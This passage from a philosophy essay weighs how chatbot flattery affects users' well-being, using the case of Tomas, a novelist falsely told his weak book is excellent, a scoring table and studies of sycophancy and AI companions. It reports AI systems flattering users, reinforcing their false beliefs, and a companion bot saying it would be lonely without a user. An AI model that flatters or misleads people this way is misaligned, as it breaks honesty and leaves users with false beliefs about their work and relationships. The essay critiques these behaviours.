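Any theory of well-being can recognise most of the harms described so far, such as lost money or an apology never made. To see where the theories disagree, we need to consider a user who suffers none of these harms.

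Tomas has spent six years writing a novel. The plot drags and the characters all talk alike, but he doesn't know whether it is any good. He gives it to a chatbot, which tells him that it is excellent. He is delighted, prints a copy for his shelf and never shows it to anyone else. He doesn't write another book, and he dies old, still proud of this one.

A hedonist will say that the chatbot made Tomas better off, because it gave him years of extra pleasure and did him no harm. The hedonist would change this verdict only if honest criticism would have led to more enjoyment in the end, perhaps because Tomas would have joined a writing group and made friends there.

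On a desire theory, whether the chatbot's answer made Tomas worse off depends on what he wanted. He wanted to write a good novel, but the chatbot isn't to blame for his failure, since the book was already weak when he uploaded it. If he also wanted an honest opinion, the chatbot frustrated that desire, and he is worse off even though he never finds out. If he only wanted encouragement, he got it. People who ask whether their work is good often want both, so the answer may have been good for him in one way and bad in another.

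On Sumner's theory of authentic happiness, how much Tomas's happiness adds to his well-being depends on how he would react to the truth. If he would say that his pride had been a sham, it adds much less, and the chatbot gave him little of value. But if he would say that he had loved writing the book and that one reader's opinion, right or wrong, had never been the point, his happiness counts in full.

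Objective list theorists can point out that Tomas has achieved little as a novelist, but that would be just as true if the chatbot had been honest. Whether he lost anything through the false praise depends on whether their list includes knowing the truth about one's own life. Theorists who include it, as Hooker does, can say that Tomas lost something, since he spent six years on the book, but they must weigh that loss against his pleasure.

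The answer is less obvious on Kauppinen's perfectionism, which holds that a single false belief is bad in itself only if it contributes to misunderstanding something. If Tomas just wanted a verdict on the book, his mistake may not make him worse off. But suppose he had been trying to work out what makes fiction good. He would now take his own flat dialogue as an example of good dialogue, and his understanding of the whole subject would suffer. Kauppinen also can't discount Tomas's mistake as he would Anna's, because Tomas, unlike Anna, asked the question.

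### Praise, honesty or silence

The size of the loss depends partly on whether a false belief is bad in itself or only the lack of something good. Suppose the praise gives Tomas 4 points of pleasure and an honest answer would take away 2. The table combines these figures with the three earlier ways of scoring true and false beliefs. The last column covers the case where the chatbot fixes his spelling and gives no opinion of the book.

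| | False praise | Honest answer | No opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasure alone | 4 | −2 | 0 |
| False belief is only a lack | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| False belief is an equal harm | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| False belief is a much greater harm | −4 | −1 | 0 |

So someone can accept the knowledge thesis and still think Tomas was better off with the praise. In the bottom row, saying nothing is best, because a true belief adds little and avoiding a false one matters most.

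These scores assume that Tomas had no opinion of his novel beforehand. If he already thought it was excellent, saying nothing would leave him with a false belief. The last column would then read 0, 0, −3 and −8, and false praise would be better for him than silence in every row, since he would be wrong either way and the praise would at least please him. Only an honest answer could correct him. In the conversations Sharma and colleagues analysed, the chatbot mostly agreed with what users already believed. On the knowledge thesis, many of those users lost only a chance to stop being wrong, unless the chatbot's agreement also made their mistakes larger or harder to give up. It often seems to have done so, because the distortion grew over time in most groups of these conversations.

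### Losses that no score can detect

Researchers could follow a thousand people like Tomas for years and find that they were happier, more satisfied and more inclined to recommend the chatbot than people who had received honest criticism. As with flattering illusions, these scores would not measure the loss that the knowledge thesis describes. The measured harms of chatbot flattery, such as less satisfying friendships, don't support the thesis, since a hedonist can also explain why they are bad.

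Researchers can measure how accurate a person's beliefs are. For example, they could ask independent readers to judge Tomas's novel and compare those judgments with his own. They would learn how wrong he is, but whether being wrong makes his life worse is a philosophical question.

The difference matters in practice for training chatbots to serve people better. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that AI companies should offer a mode that aims at users' long-term well-being instead of their immediate approval. They suggest judging it by results such as reduced regret, progress towards goals, better relationships and more accurate beliefs. Regret is a poor guide here, because people regret a false belief only if they discover that it is false. A chatbot trained only to reduce regret could score well by telling comforting falsehoods that nobody is likely to check. Including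 accurate beliefs in the list would help prevent this. A hedonist would include them only as a sign that people will do well later, but on the knowledge thesis, accurate beliefs about one's own life belong there for their own sake.

### Does the chatbot care?

Some users care less about a chatbot's opinion of their work than about its apparent affection for them. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) quotes a man who had grown attached to a companion on the app Replika. He knew she was "a program", but she was real to him, and she told him she would be alone without him. He began to worry about what would happen to her if he could no longer talk to her, and he stopped their conversations for a day because he couldn't resolve this worry.

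It is hard to say what this man is wrong about. He could pass a quiz on how chatbots work, but his guilt makes sense only if someone is waiting for him. Volpato, Stumpf and DeBruine (2026) found a milder version of this in *Generative Confidants*, a study of the diaries, interviews and chat records of 24 people who regularly used AI for emotional support. The chatbots' warm, personal language seemed to discourage users from remembering that they were talking to a machine trained to converse. If life knowledge requires keeping a fact in mind when it matters, and not just being able to state it, these users may have less of it than they appear to.

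Users who call their relationship with a chatbot real aren't necessarily mistaken. In one group of conversations that Sharma and colleagues describe, people treated the chatbot as a husband, wife or soulmate, and more than half explicitly said that this was real and not role-play. Some may have meant only that their own feelings were real, which could well be true. Others may have meant that the chatbot loved them back. Scientists and philosophers disagree about whether any AI system could have feelings, but a chatbot's declaration of love is weak evidence that it has them, since it has learned from human writing how people in love talk.

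If the chatbot feels nothing, a user who is sure of its love resembles Delphine, whose husband was an undercover police officer. Both lack a loving partner and don't know it. One difference is that Delphine's husband intended to mislead her. Knox and colleagues list deception among the basic harms that AI companions can do, and define it as wilful misrepresentation that leads someone to believe something false. It is unclear whether a chatbot can wilfully misrepresent anything, though a company that designs one to seem loving can. On the knowledge thesis, the user is worse off for being wrong about the relationship, whether or not anyone meant to mislead them.

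### The case for sparing the user

People who use chatbots for comfort are often struggling. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, studied 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a Reddit forum on ChatGPT. Many users found its flattery irritating, and some proposed bad business ideas to see whether it would object. But people dealing with trauma, mental illness or isolation often wanted affirmation and said that it helped them. People who post about chatbots on Reddit aren't typical users, and their reports of how they felt can't show whether they were better off overall. Still, for someone with nobody else to talk to, feeling better tonight may matter much more than having an accurate view of an old quarrel.

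The truth can also hurt someone without helping them. One user with health anxiety complained that ChatGPT gave figures about illnesses whenever asked, which made the anxiety worse. The chatbot was again too agreeable, this time by providing facts. A friend might have asked why the user wanted them. This user could be better off without the figures even if knowing about one's own health is good in itself, because general statistics reveal little about any one person's health.

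Another reason for restraint is that the chatbot may not know the truth. It has heard only one side of the quarrel, and readers disagree about how good a novel is. A chatbot that confidently tells someone they behaved badly may hurt them and leave them with a false belief. The critical AI in the live chats of Cheng and colleagues would have done this to every participant who was in the right.

These are good reasons for a chatbot to be gentle, admit uncertainty and sometimes say nothing, but they seldom require it to say anything false. Anderson and colleagues distinguish supporting someone from endorsing their beliefs. A chatbot can tell a lonely user that the past month sounds awful without agreeing that their sister is plotting against them. It could tell Tomas which chapter works best and ask whether he wants a full critique. If he says no, he has chosen not to know, as people do with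 Stasi files and genetic tests.

False praise also harms people whose work is good. Suppose another writer, Ilse, has written a superb novel, and the same chatbot tells her it is excellent. She now has a true belief, but the chatbot would have said the same if the book had been terrible. Hawkins would say she loses nothing by being right only by luck, whereas Hurka would say she has only part of the value of knowing. Either way, if Ilse realises that the chatbot praises everyone, she can no longer use its praise to decide whether to send the book to a publisher.

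The hardest case is a user who knowingly asks for flattery. Anderson and colleagues want people to choose whether a chatbot carries out their requests, thinks a problem through with them or challenges them. They also want the chatbot to explain its objections and let users overrule it. If most people then choose flattery, as a majority did in the study by Ibrahim and colleagues, those who most need the honest mode may not use it. But the participants in that study had no labels showing which AI was which. Someone who deliberately switches on a flattering mode knows not to take its praise as an honest judgment, and could enjoy it without being misled, much as people enjoy computer flattery they know is insincere. They might still forget that the mode is on. A reminder on the screen might help, although in the experiments on personal conflicts, telling people that a reply came from an AI did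 not weaken its effect. Participants in those experiments were not told that the AI had been instructed to agree with them, which would be more useful to know.
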